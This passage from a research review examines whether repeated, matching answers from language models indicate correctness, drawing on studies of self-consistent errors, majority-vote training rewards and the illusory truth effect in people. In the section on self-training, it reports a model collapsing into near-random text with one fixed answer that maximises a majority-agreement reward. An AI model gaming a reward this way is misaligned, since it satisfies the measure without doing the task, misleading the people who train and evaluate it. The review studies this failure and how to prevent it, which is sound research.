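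Mehta called a question consistent for a model if the model's ten runs on it followed at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they followed four or more. Runs with different actions can reach the same final answer, so this consistency differs from the agreement between answers that a chatbot user sees. The last column of the table gives the difference in accuracy on the 132 easy questions, which the four models together answered correctly at least 80% of the time.

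| Model | Accuracy on consistent questions | Accuracy on inconsistent questions | Difference, all questions (points) | Difference, easy questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 45.3 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 32.8 | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 26.1 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 17.6 | 11.2 |

Difficulty therefore explains much of the overall difference, and Claude showed no difference on easy questions. The figures for Claude and GPT-5 are rough, because they answered only nine and eight easy questions inconsistently, respectively. Claude also got more than 90% of the easy questions right whether it was consistent or not, which left little room for a difference. The difficulty rating may make the differences look too small. It includes each model's own results, so a question that one model often failed was less likely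 to count as easy.

Confounding by question difficulty does little harm to a user who can't judge how hard a question is for a model, because disagreement between samples may reveal the difficulty. A user who already knows that the question is easy learns less from agreement, and might learn almost nothing if the model is Claude.

Mehta also looked at final answers. When three runs gave the same answer, Llama, Claude and GPT-5 were right 87% to 88% of the time, compared with 74% to 82% for a single run. The three runs agreed on 54% to 62% of the questions. Gemini's accuracy was 73.4% when its answers agreed, barely above its 72.2% for a single run, although it had the largest difference between consistent and inconsistent action sequences. Comparing Gemini's steps across runs therefore gave a useful warning that comparing only its answers would have missed.

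Taking the most common of three answers raised accuracy by at most two points, far less than PaLM-540B gained on school mathematics with 40 samples. Mehta's explanation is that an agent often does not recover from an early wrong action, so its errors repeat.

Measures of consistency predicted wrong majority answers with an AUROC between 0.62 for Claude and 0.78 for Gemini. These figures are somewhat inflated, because Mehta reports the best of several measures for each model. In a smaller comparison of three of the models, consistency scored between 0.65 and 0.74, while the models' own confidence ratings scored between 0.48 and 0.55, close to guessing. Scale AI similarly found that the stated confidence of OpenAI's o3 had a calibration error of 34% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Random confidence figures would have given 36%.

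Agreement was not well calibrated either. The share of runs with the same final answer differed from the share of correct answers by an average of about 15 percentage points for Claude and GPT-5, 17 for Gemini and 9 for Llama. Agreement matched accuracy less closely for the newer models than for o1-preview on SimpleQA, but the results are only loosely comparable. Mehta used different questions and a temperature of 0.7, which by itself makes answers agree more often than they would if sampled from the model's unadjusted probabilities.

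### Requiring nine matching answers out of ten

In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models the same multiple-choice questions ten times at each of three temperatures. They counted a question as consistent if at least nine of the ten answers were the same. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions with five.

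| Test and model | Temperature | Average accuracy | Consistent questions | Accuracy on consistent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux, Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 59.0% | 53% | 81% |
| MMLU-Redux, Llama-3-8B | 1.0 | 42.8% | 11% | 94% |
| MMLU-Redux, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3 | 80.5% | 98% | 81% |
| MMLU-Redux, Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 80.5% | 94% | 83% |
| MedQA, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 0.7 | 70.1% | 60% | 79% |
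| MedQA, BioMistral-7B | 0.3 | 37.1% | 75% | 34% |
| MedQA, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.0 | 30.0% | 43% | 19% |

On MMLU-Redux, requiring agreement raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B, a small model, by 22 points at temperature 0.3 but left 47% of the questions without an accepted answer. At temperature 1.0, it raised accuracy by 51 points but left 89% without one. The requirement changed almost nothing for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, because that model answered nearly every question consistently. At temperature 0.3, it was consistently right on 80% of the questions and consistently wrong on 18%. These shares correspond closely to the stable-right and stable-wrong groups of the worked example, and repetition could filter out only the remaining 2%.

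On the medical questions, the requirement raised accuracy by about nine points for Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, which had extra training on medical text, but lowered it for several weaker models. If a model has learned little about a subject, its most stable answers can come from biases unrelated to the question, such as favouring one option.

Some of the lowest figures probably have another cause. The original Llama 7B model answered 16% to 20% of the MedQA questions consistently, depending on temperature, and got none of these right. Choosing the same letter every time would have answered about one question in five correctly, so a score of zero suggests a fault in the procedure. The software may have counted replies it couldn't read as identical wrong answers. The same fault could have lowered the scores of other weak models, so the losses on MedQA are less certain than the gains on MMLU-Redux.

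### Alternatives behind a consistent answer

A model can give consistent answers while still assigning substantial probability to more than one answer. Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, studied this with number sequences that have several correct continuations. After 7, 11, 15, the rule 4*x* + 3 gives 19, while a rule that combines the binary digits of two numbers gives 15. Using greedy decoding, they asked a model for the next number in one conversation and for the rule in another, then checked whether the rule gave that number.

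They fitted 67% of the time for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, and 82% of the time for GPT-4. Choosing at random among the valid answers would have given about 9% and 15%. Bartsch and colleagues could read token probabilities only for text-davinci-003. When it continued a sequence, it almost always gave the other correct continuations higher probabilities than any incorrect one, which suggests that it had not settled on a single rule. Because these alternatives were also correct, the experiment does not show how much probability a model gives the right answer when it consistently gives a wrong one.

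The trials by Pinhanez and colleagues give indirect evidence from later models. Llama-3-8B answered 53% of the MMLU-Redux questions consistently at temperature 0.3, but only 11% at temperature 1. So for many of the questions it answered consistently at 0.3, another option must have had a substantial probability.

Low temperatures hide such alternatives, as the earlier example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 showed. An answer with a probability of 0.7 and a single alternative would pass the nine-in-ten test about 90% of the time at temperature 0.3, but only about 15% of the time at temperature 1. Answers usually need a higher probability to pass at temperature 1, which helps explain why the few answers Llama-3-8B gave consistently at that temperature were right so often.

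### From a question set to a single answer

All these researchers averaged over questions, and the pattern they found is harder to detect in small groups of questions. Xiao and colleagues randomly divided 3,610 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset into groups and tested Sim-Any within each group. Groups had to contain five or six questions on average for at least 60% of them to show a statistically significant difference. The 30 samples for a single question may be too few for such a test. Still, an association across a whole dataset does not establish that similarity separates right from wrong answers to any one question.

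How often matching answers are correct also depends on the model and the subject. On MedQA at temperature 0.3, Pinhanez and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between a model's overall accuracy and its accuracy on questions it answered consistently. When Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B gave at least nine matching answers in the same test, it was right 74% of the time, while BioMistral-7B was right 34% of the time. Both models' answers would look equally reliable to a user who did not know how accurate each model is on medical questions.

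A service may not fully apply the temperature that a user requests. Mehta first ran Gemini 3 Pro at a temperature of 0.7 and got identical action sequences in more than 99% of runs. The service did not fully apply that temperature until Mehta also changed top-p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens. After that, ten runs of the same question produced an average of 3.2 different sequences.

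## Errors that a model repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers that users can't catch by asking again because the model repeats them. They counted these errors in models of different sizes and tested several ways of detecting them.

For each question, the researchers compared the model's greedy-decoded answer with a reference answer. If it was wrong, they drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. A language program then compared the answers in pairs and treated two as equivalent if each implied the other. The researchers called an error self-consistent if all 15 samples had the same meaning as the greedy answer, and inconsistent otherwise.

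The result depends on the temperature, as it does in the nine-in-ten test. If a model has only two possible answers to a question and gives the wrong one with probability 0.82 at temperature 1, all 15 samples would be wrong about 5% of the time at that temperature, and about half the time at temperature 0.5. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues call self-consistent would therefore vary for a user whose service samples at temperature 1.

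### Repeated errors in larger models

Tan and colleagues tested nine open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families on science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. The models had between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, the learned numbers that determine a model's output. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

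Tan and colleagues expect these errors to persist as models grow. Their evidence comes from models released in 2024, the largest of which is small compared with today's leading systems, so the trend may not continue.

Even if this does continue, a repeated answer won't necessarily become less likely to be right. The table below shows why, using the three groups of questions from the earlier worked example. The shares in the first three columns of figures are invented, and the model is right half the time on unstable questions.

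| Model | Stable-right | Stable-wrong | Unstable | Share of errors that repeat | One answer is correct | Repeated answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 10% | 50% | 29% | 65% | 80% |
| Large | 75% | 10% | 15% | 57% | 82.5% | 88% |
| Large, more stable errors | 75% | 12% | 13% | 65% | 81.5% | 86% |

In the bottom row, the large model makes more stable errors than the small one, and 65% of its errors repeat, compared with 29% for the small model. Its repeated answers are still correct more often than the small model's, because stable right answers increase by a larger factor than stable errors from the small model to the large one. Asking again is less useful with the large model, since a long run of matching answers raises the probability of being right by about 5 points, compared with 15 for the small model.

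In trials by Pinhanez and colleagues, Llama-3-8B was consistently wrong on about 10% of general-knowledge questions at temperature 0.3, and these made up about a quarter of its errors. The larger Llama-3.3-70B was consistently wrong on 18%, which made up more than 90% of its errors. Still, 81% of each model's consistent answers were right.

Tan and colleagues counted only errors, so we cannot calculate from their counts how often a repeated answer is right. We would also need the number of right answers that repeat.

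### Whether other signals reveal a repeated error

To test detection methods, Tan and colleagues built two sets of answers for each model and dataset, with the same number of errors and the same number of right answers in both sets. The errors in one set were all inconsistent, and those in the other were all self-consistent. The table gives the results for Llama3.1-8b on SciQ.

| Method | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
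|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal values | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy did worse than guessing on self-consistent errors. Much of this follows from how the researchers chose the errors. An error whose samples all agree has an entropy of zero, the best possible score. A right answer ties with it if its own samples all agree and scores worse if they vary. The AUROC counts a tie as half, so it equals half the share of right answers with zero entropy. For example, if 92% of the right answers had zero entropy, the AUROC would be 0.46.

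The measured values don't have to follow this rule exactly, because the researchers calculated entropy from 10 samples but defined the errors with 15. Across four models and both datasets, the values ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Selecting errors this way also makes semantic entropy look better on inconsistent errors, because each of those had at least one sample that disagreed. Neither figure measures how well the method works on an ordinary mixture of errors.

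The results for the other three methods are more informative because none of them compares samples. All three did worse on self-consistent errors. This is unsurprising for token probability, since a repeated answer usually has a high probability. The classifier, which uses values that the model computes while producing its answer, still separated many of the repeated errors from right answers. When the researchers trained it on TriviaQA and tested it on SciQ, its AUROC on self-consistent errors fell from 0.79 to 0.73. The model's internal values therefore contain some information about these errors, but a user who only counts matching answers has no access to it.

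### Gene lists that stayed the same

Newer models can also repeat a wrong answer even when given the information they need. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table comparing gene activity in lung tumours and nearby lymph nodes. DESeq2, a standard statistical program, had calculated each gene's adjusted p-value, which scientists use to limit the share of false discoveries. The models had to select genes from the table according to stated rules.

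Riasat ran each prompt ten times and compared the models' lists with reference lists taken directly from the statistics. The score is the number of genes in both lists divided by the number in either, so 1 means identical lists and 0 means no overlap.

| Task | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List genes with adjusted p-values up to 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| List genes with values above 0.05 and up to 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
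| Choose the 20 most promising of 127 borderline genes | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

On the third task, each model gave the same list in all ten runs. On the other two, the lists were usually identical too. Riasat set the temperature to zero, so this stability does not show how probable each model's list was.

The middle row is the clearest evidence of repeated error. The task required only reading one column and applying two limits, and 35 genes qualified. Gemini scored 0.28, which is what it would have received for listing all 127 genes with values between 0.05 and 0.15. Another measure in the same work fits this explanation, because it shows that one of the two lists contained everything in the other.

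The other two rows are harder to interpret. No gene in the table had a value of 0.05 or less, so the right answer to the first task was an empty list. GPT-5.2 and Gemini apparently returned one, while Claude presumably listed genes that did not qualify. On the third task, the prompt asked the models to consider both the p-value and the size of the difference in gene activity, but the reference list ranked genes by p-value alone. GPT-5.2 shared only five of 20 genes with that list, which may be because it followed the prompt.

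On a further ranking task, Claude named in every run 20 genes that were not in the table. This may be a serious repeated error, but it is strange enough to suggest another possible cause, a technical fault that kept the table from reaching the model. Riasat used only one dataset, so we can infer little from the scores about how often such errors occur in other scientific work.

### Consistency between producing and judging

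Some systems have a model check its own work, but the model may not apply the same standard when checking as it did when doing the work. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured this with 12 tests on ten models. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the correct answer, then has to solve the rewritten question. The model is consistent if it chooses "none of the above". In another, it gives a correct answer with deliberately incomplete reasoning, then has to judge whether the reasoning is incomplete.

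A model could give the same diagnosis in every sample and still fail to identify the gaps in its explanation.

Mancoridis and Hitzig compared these scores with 215 mistakes that AI systems had made in conversations with patients and that clinicians had confirmed. In one case, a patient with heart disease reported chest tightness. The model mainly discussed anxiety and mentioned emergency care only as a step to take if certain symptoms appeared. The researchers sorted the mistakes into 49 medical concepts, such as triage and epilepsy, and calculated how many mistakes each model reproduced for each concept. This gave them 440 model-concept pairs.

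More consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy on medical exam questions. The coefficient for consistency in their statistical model was 1.116, which means that a pair with a consistency score one standard deviation (0.21) higher had about 26% higher odds of reproducing a mistake. The association was significant (p = 0.036) when the researchers allowed for similarities among results from the same model or concept.

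The link holds between models, but when Mancoridis and Hitzig compared concepts within each model, the coefficient fell to 0.147 and was no longer significant (p = 0.66). Someone who uses a single model could not tell, by comparing its consistency on epilepsy and on asthma, which subject is more likely to produce these mistakes.

The comparison between models is also fragile. The 440 pairs cover 49 concepts, so they come from only about nine models. The result depends heavily on the test with incomplete reasoning, which, like many of the medical mistakes, involves leaving out something important. Without that test, the coefficient drops to 0.617 and is no longer significant under the stricter calculation (p = 0.24). A tendency to say yes could also raise a model's consistency score, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated the two. Their result is a reason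 not to choose a medical model for its consistency alone, but it does not establish that making a model more consistent causes more mistakes.

### Errors learned from training data

A model might repeat a false claim because the claim was common in its training text. If many web pages give the same wrong date, the model may assign that date a high probability, and most samples will then contain it. Tan and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause of self-consistent errors, along with biases from later training on example answers, but they did not test either one.

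Researchers could directly test whether widespread misconceptions cause a model's repeated errors by training similar models on text with and without a chosen false claim, then comparing how often the models repeat it. Existing evidence is indirect. If misconceptions caused most of these errors, different models should repeat many of the same ones, but Tan and colleagues found little overlap between the two models they compared.

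Repeated errors could come from training on people's ratings as well as from false claims in the data. This training can concentrate a model's probability on one answer. If that answer is wrong, an error that used to vary could start to repeat, although the evidence on calibration does not show how often this happens.

### An earlier answer kept in view

When a user repeats a question in the same conversation, the model can draw on its first answer. Researchers at Google DeepMind and University College London measured how much this matters, working mainly with Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*). They asked it to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak.

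The researchers then used a second prompt to ask the model for a final answer, either showing its first choice or replacing it with "xx". The prompt also described advice from another model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first choice, opposed it, or was hidden. The other model did not exist, so the researchers could choose the advice themselves.

The model changed its choice in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When its first answer was visible but the advice was hidden, the model never changed its choice. That prompt gave the model no new reason to trust its choice, yet its confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities, was 21 percentage points too high on average. When both the answer and the advice were hidden, the average error in its confidence was close to zero.

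Getting the same answer twice in one conversation is therefore weaker evidence than getting it in two separate conversations.

Kumaran and colleagues tested three possible explanations:

- *Copying.* They asked the model which of two numbers was even and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed this wrong answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% when its own correct answer was visible. It was therefore not simply copying. The task was very easy, however, so the model might correct a plausible wrong latitude less often.
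- *Reading instead of recalling.* The model could read its earlier answer in the prompt but had to recall the latitudes from training. The researchers removed this difference by inventing cities and listing their latitudes in the prompt. The effect remained, with changes in 17.2% of trials when the answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden.
- *Whose answer it was.* When the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model, the effect disappeared. The model changed a visible answer in 33.2% of trials and a hidden one in 31.3%.

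The researchers attribute the effect to a drive for self-consistency, a term they take from research on people. They show that presenting the answer as the model's own makes a difference, but they do not identify the process inside the model that causes it.

Opposing advice had a strong effect in the other direction, leading the model to change 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones. Suppose a model gives its choice a probability of 0.75, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the probability should fall to about 0.56, so the model should keep its choice. When the first answer was hidden, Gemma lowered its confidence by about 2.6 times as much as the rule requires, on average. In this example, a drop that large would lower the probability to about 0.27 and reverse the choice.

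A user who replies "I think that's wrong" might have a similar effect, although the experiment used advice presented as coming from a model, not an objection from the user. If so, when a user asks again in the same conversation, both a repeated answer and a changed one would be hard to interpret. The model may keep a wrong answer because that answer is already in the conversation, or give up a right one because the user disagreed.

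Kumaran and colleagues also found the preference for visible answers in GPT-4o and o1-preview. They used only multiple-choice questions, so the size of the effect in ordinary conversation is uncertain. The preference also cannot explain errors that recur in separate conversations when memory is off.

### Rewards for matching the majority

Some training methods reward a model for giving the same answer repeatedly. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model answers training questions, a program scores the answers, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics, the program usually checks each answer against a known solution. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without the solutions. The model answered each problem 32 times, and each answer received a reward of 1 if it matched the most common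 answer and 0 otherwise.

This worked well at first. The model's accuracy on separate competition problems peaked at about twice its level before training. On two of the three sets of training problems, the method did about as well as training with known solutions.

The third set, DAPO, was harder. Accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. At the same time, the rewards rose suddenly, because the answers agreed more as they became less accurate. In the end, the model wrote an almost random string of text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. A model that always gives the same answer always matches its own majority and so earns the maximum reward.

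Shafayat and colleagues also trained the model directly on the test problems, again without solutions. On a set of 30 competition problems, accuracy did not collapse, but the model settled on a single answer to nearly every problem. If someone sampled this model repeatedly, its answers would usually agree whether they were right or wrong. Agreement may have been a useful sign of correctness before the training, but the training removed most of the variation it depended on.

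The researchers found several ways to prevent or delay the collapse. One was to stop training when accuracy began to fall on a small set of problems with known solutions, and 1% of DAPO was enough for this. Another was to take the majority answers from the original model and keep them fixed, so that the targets did not change as the model did. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse.

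*TRUER* (2026), a paper on correcting these rewards, shows how they can reinforce an error. Suppose 18 of 32 answers to a question share one error, ten are correct, and four contain other errors. The 18 receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, so the average is about 0.56. A common training method compares each reward with that average, which puts the shared error 0.44 above it and the correct answer 0.56 below. Training can then give the error an even larger majority in the next round. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that wrong majorities are much more common on harder problems.

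Drawing more answers does not correct an error that the model makes most of the time. If a model gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and one wrong answer with probability 0.6, the majority is wrong in about 68% of groups of five answers, 79% of groups of 15, and 98% of groups of 101. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for questions with two possible answers. It also notes that a large wrong majority can look highly reliable and generally cannot be identified without outside information.

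These arguments consider one question at a time, but each training step combines many questions and changes parameters that affect all of them. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) compared the changes that majority rewards and rewards based on known solutions would make to a model. In five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the two changes pointed in the same direction within measurement error.

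In one training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, yet the researchers estimated that the combined change to the parameters would still make right answers more likely on 82% of them. The errors on different questions pushed the parameters in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out, while the correct rewards pushed them in a common direction.

Wilson and colleagues tested this explanation by corrupting the rewards. Reversing up to 30% of them at random did not alter the direction of the change. But the direction was no longer right when they reversed the same share by a rule that applied to every question and targeted the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones.

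Their result applies to individual training steps. Over a full run, training with known solutions still produced a model whose majority answers were more accurate on new problems. None of these experiments shows whether majority rewards have caused repeated errors in the chatbots that most people use.

Wilson and colleagues expect majority rewards to fail when many questions share the same kind of error, as with widely held misconceptions, or when training repeats the same questions until the errors build up. They measured the cancellation on mathematics problems, so their prediction is still untested for the factual errors that Tan and colleagues counted.

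## How repetition affects belief and trust in a source

People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen or heard it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect and have studied it since the 1970s, mostly with trivia, headlines and advertising claims. It could affect someone who reads the same answer in five conversations with a language model, whether or not they consciously conclude from the repetition that the model is sure. Related experiments test whether repetition makes a source seem more credible, and whether people notice when several reports come from one source.

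### The illusory truth effect

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first reported the illusory truth effect in 1977. According to *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021), participants in that study judged the truth of plausible statements in three sessions. Some statements were true, such as that lithium is the lightest metal, and others were false, such as that the capybara is the largest marsupial. In the second and third sessions, half of the statements were new and half had appeared before. Truth ratings of the repeated statements rose from session to session, as much for false statements as for true ones.

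The researchers chose which statements to repeat, so repetition was no evidence that a statement was true. Other experimenters have since found the effect after gaps of minutes, weeks and months. It even appears with statements that contradict what people know, such as the claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 366 results from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. It reports the effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between the average truth ratings of repeated and new statements divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings vary. Small studies with weak results often go unpublished, which can make an effect look larger than it is. The estimate corrected for this is 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. A supplementary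 table gives 0.57, apparently before the correction.

If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.37 means that a randomly chosen repeated statement has a higher rating than a randomly chosen new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. Repetition therefore raises ratings modestly on average, but Ye and colleagues found that the size of the effect varied widely between studies.

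### Why familiar statements seem truer

The most common explanation for why repetition increases belief is processing fluency, the ease with which someone takes in information. A statement is easier to process the second time, and people treat this ease as a sign of truth. They may have learned to do so because the statements they often encounter in everyday life are usually true. Hassan and Barber cite experiments in which people also gave higher truth ratings to statements presented in an easy-to-read font or in clear speech.

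Repetition can make a statement's words and its idea easier to process. If familiar words were the main cause of increased belief, a reworded statement should gain less belief than an exact repeat. Pillai and Fazio, in *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, tested this with real headlines about the same events from different news outlets. Their 262 participants saw some headlines three times in the same wording and others in three different wordings, then rated the truth of a final version of each. On a scale from 1 to 6, new headlines averaged 3.64, those with identical wording 3.84 and those with varied wording 3.81. The difference between identical and varied wording was not significant, which suggests that familiarity with the idea matters most. A language model's replies that give the same fact in different words could therefore increase belief about as much as identical replies.

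Unkelbach and Rom propose a related theory, that a statement feels easier to process the better its parts fit together in memory. Someone who reads that the zipper comes from Norway may not connect the two at first, but reading the claim links them, so they seem to belong together the next time. On this view, a false statement can create such links as well as a true one.

Repetition can also make people more likely to think that a statement is being used as fake news on social media, according to three preregistered experiments in *Repetition increases both the perceived truth and fakeness of information* (Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach, 2020). When the researchers' question did not mention social media, repetition made statements seem less false. What people infer from familiarity thus depends partly on the question they are trying to answer.

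### How belief changes over many repetitions

Most experimenters repeat a statement no more than three times. To test more repetitions, Hassan and Barber showed people obscure trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. The participants rated how interesting each statement was. A week later, they rated on a scale from 1 to 6 how true those statements and some new ones were.

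| Times seen a week earlier | Average truth rating, first experiment | Average truth rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, having seen a statement once before raised its rating by 0.62 points. The next eight exposures together added 0.52, and the 18 after those added 0.09, which was not statistically significant.

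Hassan and Barber conclude that belief rises with repetition along a logarithmic curve, which gets flatter but never stops rising. This curve fits their data better than a straight line does. But each doubling on a logarithmic curve adds the same amount. They add one to the number of exposures, so going from 0 to 1 is one doubling and going from 9 to 27 is about one and a half. The second step should therefore have raised the ratings more than the first, but it raised them far less. The ratings flattened faster than a logarithmic curve would and may have stopped rising altogether.

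The experiments were small. Many participants dropped out before the second session, leaving 51 and 57 people in the final analyses. The researchers used only true statements because they did not want to leave anyone with false beliefs. They rely on earlier work, such as Hasher's, for the finding that repetition works equally well on unfamiliar false statements.

The probability of a right answer in the earlier worked example also levels off, but only because few unstable questions remain to be filtered out. The participants' ratings leveled off without this filtering, so the similar shapes are not evidence that people's belief matches the strength of what they have observed.

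### Reading a claim and judging it

The effect of repetition on belief depends heavily on what people do when they first see a statement. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) showed people 60 claims about products from invented brands, such as that a product's nutrients help reduce tiredness. Labels identified some claims as advertising and others as results of scientific studies, while the rest had no source. Participants then solved some arithmetic problems and rated how true these claims and 60 new ones were.

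One group of 527 people only read the claims at first. They later rated the repeated claims as truer than the new ones, a pattern called the illusory truth effect, and the labels made no significant difference. Another 519 people judged the truth of each claim when they first read it, and their later ratings of repeated and new claims did not differ significantly.

Bell and colleagues suggest that people who judge a claim sometimes remember their verdict and use it later instead of the feeling of ease. In support of this, people who had judged the claims gave slightly lower ratings in the final test to repeated claims with an advertising label than to other repeated claims.

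The protection may not last. Nadarevic and Erdfelder had earlier found that the effect could return if the final test came a week later. This would explain why Hasher's participants, whose sessions were weeks apart, showed the effect even though they had judged every statement from the start.

Telling people that a claim is false can also help, but the method matters. Ye and colleagues estimated the effect of repetition on perceived truth at 0.43 when participants received no information about whether the statements were true. The estimate was −0.21 when participants learned that everything a particular source had said was false, so repeated statements seemed slightly less true than new ones, although the confidence interval just included zero. It was −0.90 when participants learned after the first viewing which statements were false. With simple "false" labels, it was 0.27, but too uncertain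 to tell whether the labels had helped. The 0.43 estimate rests on 287 results, and the others rest on 5 to 16 each.

### Whether the source gains credibility

If a familiar statement seems truer, the person who made it may seem more trustworthy too. Mattavelli, Brambilla and Unkelbach (2025), in *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility*, tested this in four preregistered experiments. In the first, 90 participants saw 20 repeated and 20 unrepeated statements from 40 people. Participants rated the repeated statements as truer and the people who made them as more credible.

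The second experiment, with 65 participants, tested whether this credibility would extend to other claims. Participants rated the truth of repeated and unrepeated statements, then judged new statements from the same people. They found the sources of the repeated statements more credible here too, even though the new statements were unfamiliar.

In the third experiment, 180 participants saw the statements without first rating their truth, and the effect did not appear. This suggested that a familiar statement might benefit its source only if people have already judged whether it is true. The fourth experiment makes that unlikely, because the effect appeared whatever task participants did while viewing the statements. It had 435 participants, more than the first three experiments combined. The third result may have been due to chance, but that experiment was larger than either of the two that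 had shown the effect.

The second experiment is the most relevant to users of language models. Someone who has seen a chatbot repeat an answer about a physicist might also trust its answer about a local official more, although the model's accuracy on the two subjects could be very different. However, participants in the experiment knew almost nothing about the 40 people, so one familiar statement could easily affect their impression. One repeated answer may matter much less to a regular user, who has seen hundreds of the chatbot's replies.

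Repetition can also make people trust a source less. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which participants read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit system, which gives small loans to poor people. The claim that microcredit had reduced poverty appeared one, three, five or seven times in the interview. Koch and Zerback's statistical model suggested that repetition directly increased belief in the claim but also made readers suspect that someone was trying to persuade them, which lowered both their trust in the speaker and their belief in the claim.

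Users who ask a question again may be less likely to have that suspicion, because they requested the repetition themselves. If so, they would have one less reason to distrust a source that repeats itself.

### One source or several

Hearing a claim from several people who reached it independently is better evidence than hearing it several times from one person, but people often overlook this difference. Pillai and Fazio describe a 2007 experiment in which Weaver and colleagues asked people to estimate how common an opinion was. Participants had seen the opinion once, three times from one person, or three times from three people. Repetition made the opinion seem more widespread even when it came from one person.

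Foster, Huthwaite and colleagues (2012), in *Repetition, not number of sources, increases both susceptibility to misinformation and confidence*, found something similar with reports of a crime. Participants watched a video of it and later read three reports from either one eyewitness or three. Misleading claims appeared in one report or in all three. Repeated claims misled participants more, whether they came from one witness or three. In a second experiment, people who had not seen the video read the same reports and were more confident about the repeated claims, again regardless of the number of witnesses.

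Pillai and Fazio tested the difference directly in two further experiments by showing each headline next to a photograph of the person who had supposedly shared it. Some headlines appeared three times with the same person, and others with three different people. In the final experiment, Pillai and Fazio also varied the wording when three people shared a headline, so that the reports would seem more independent.

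| Experiment | New headlines | Three times from one person | Once from each of three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording throughout, 229 participants | 3.66 | 3.81 | 3.79 |
| Different wording from each of the three people, 227 participants | 3.64 | 3.81 | 3.82 |

In the final experiment, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the advantage of three people over one was 0.08 points on the six-point scale, about half of the increase from repetition itself.

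Poor memory for sources might be part of the reason. Participants in the final experiment remembered an average of 1.84 people sharing headlines that only one person had shared, and 2.11 for headlines that three had shared. But even the participants who remembered the difference best did not rate headlines from three people as truer than headlines from one. Participants also estimated that 60% of social media users would believe a repeated headline, whether one person or three had shared it, compared with 56% for a new one. They seem to have inferred agreement from familiarity, not from the number of people who had shared the headline.

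Few participants, however, thought that sharing a headline meant believing it. When the researchers asked why people had shared the headlines, only 11.5% of participants mentioned belief or accuracy. Three people who share a story because it is amusing provide little more evidence that it is true than one does, so participants may have been reasonable to ignore how many people shared a headline.

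In a 2019 experiment by Yousif, Aboody and Keil, participants read news articles that supported a claim, such as that a new tax policy would help the economy. The articles cited either several experts or the same expert each time. Both versions made participants more confident in the claim, and participants did not distinguish between them. The researchers called this the illusion of consensus.

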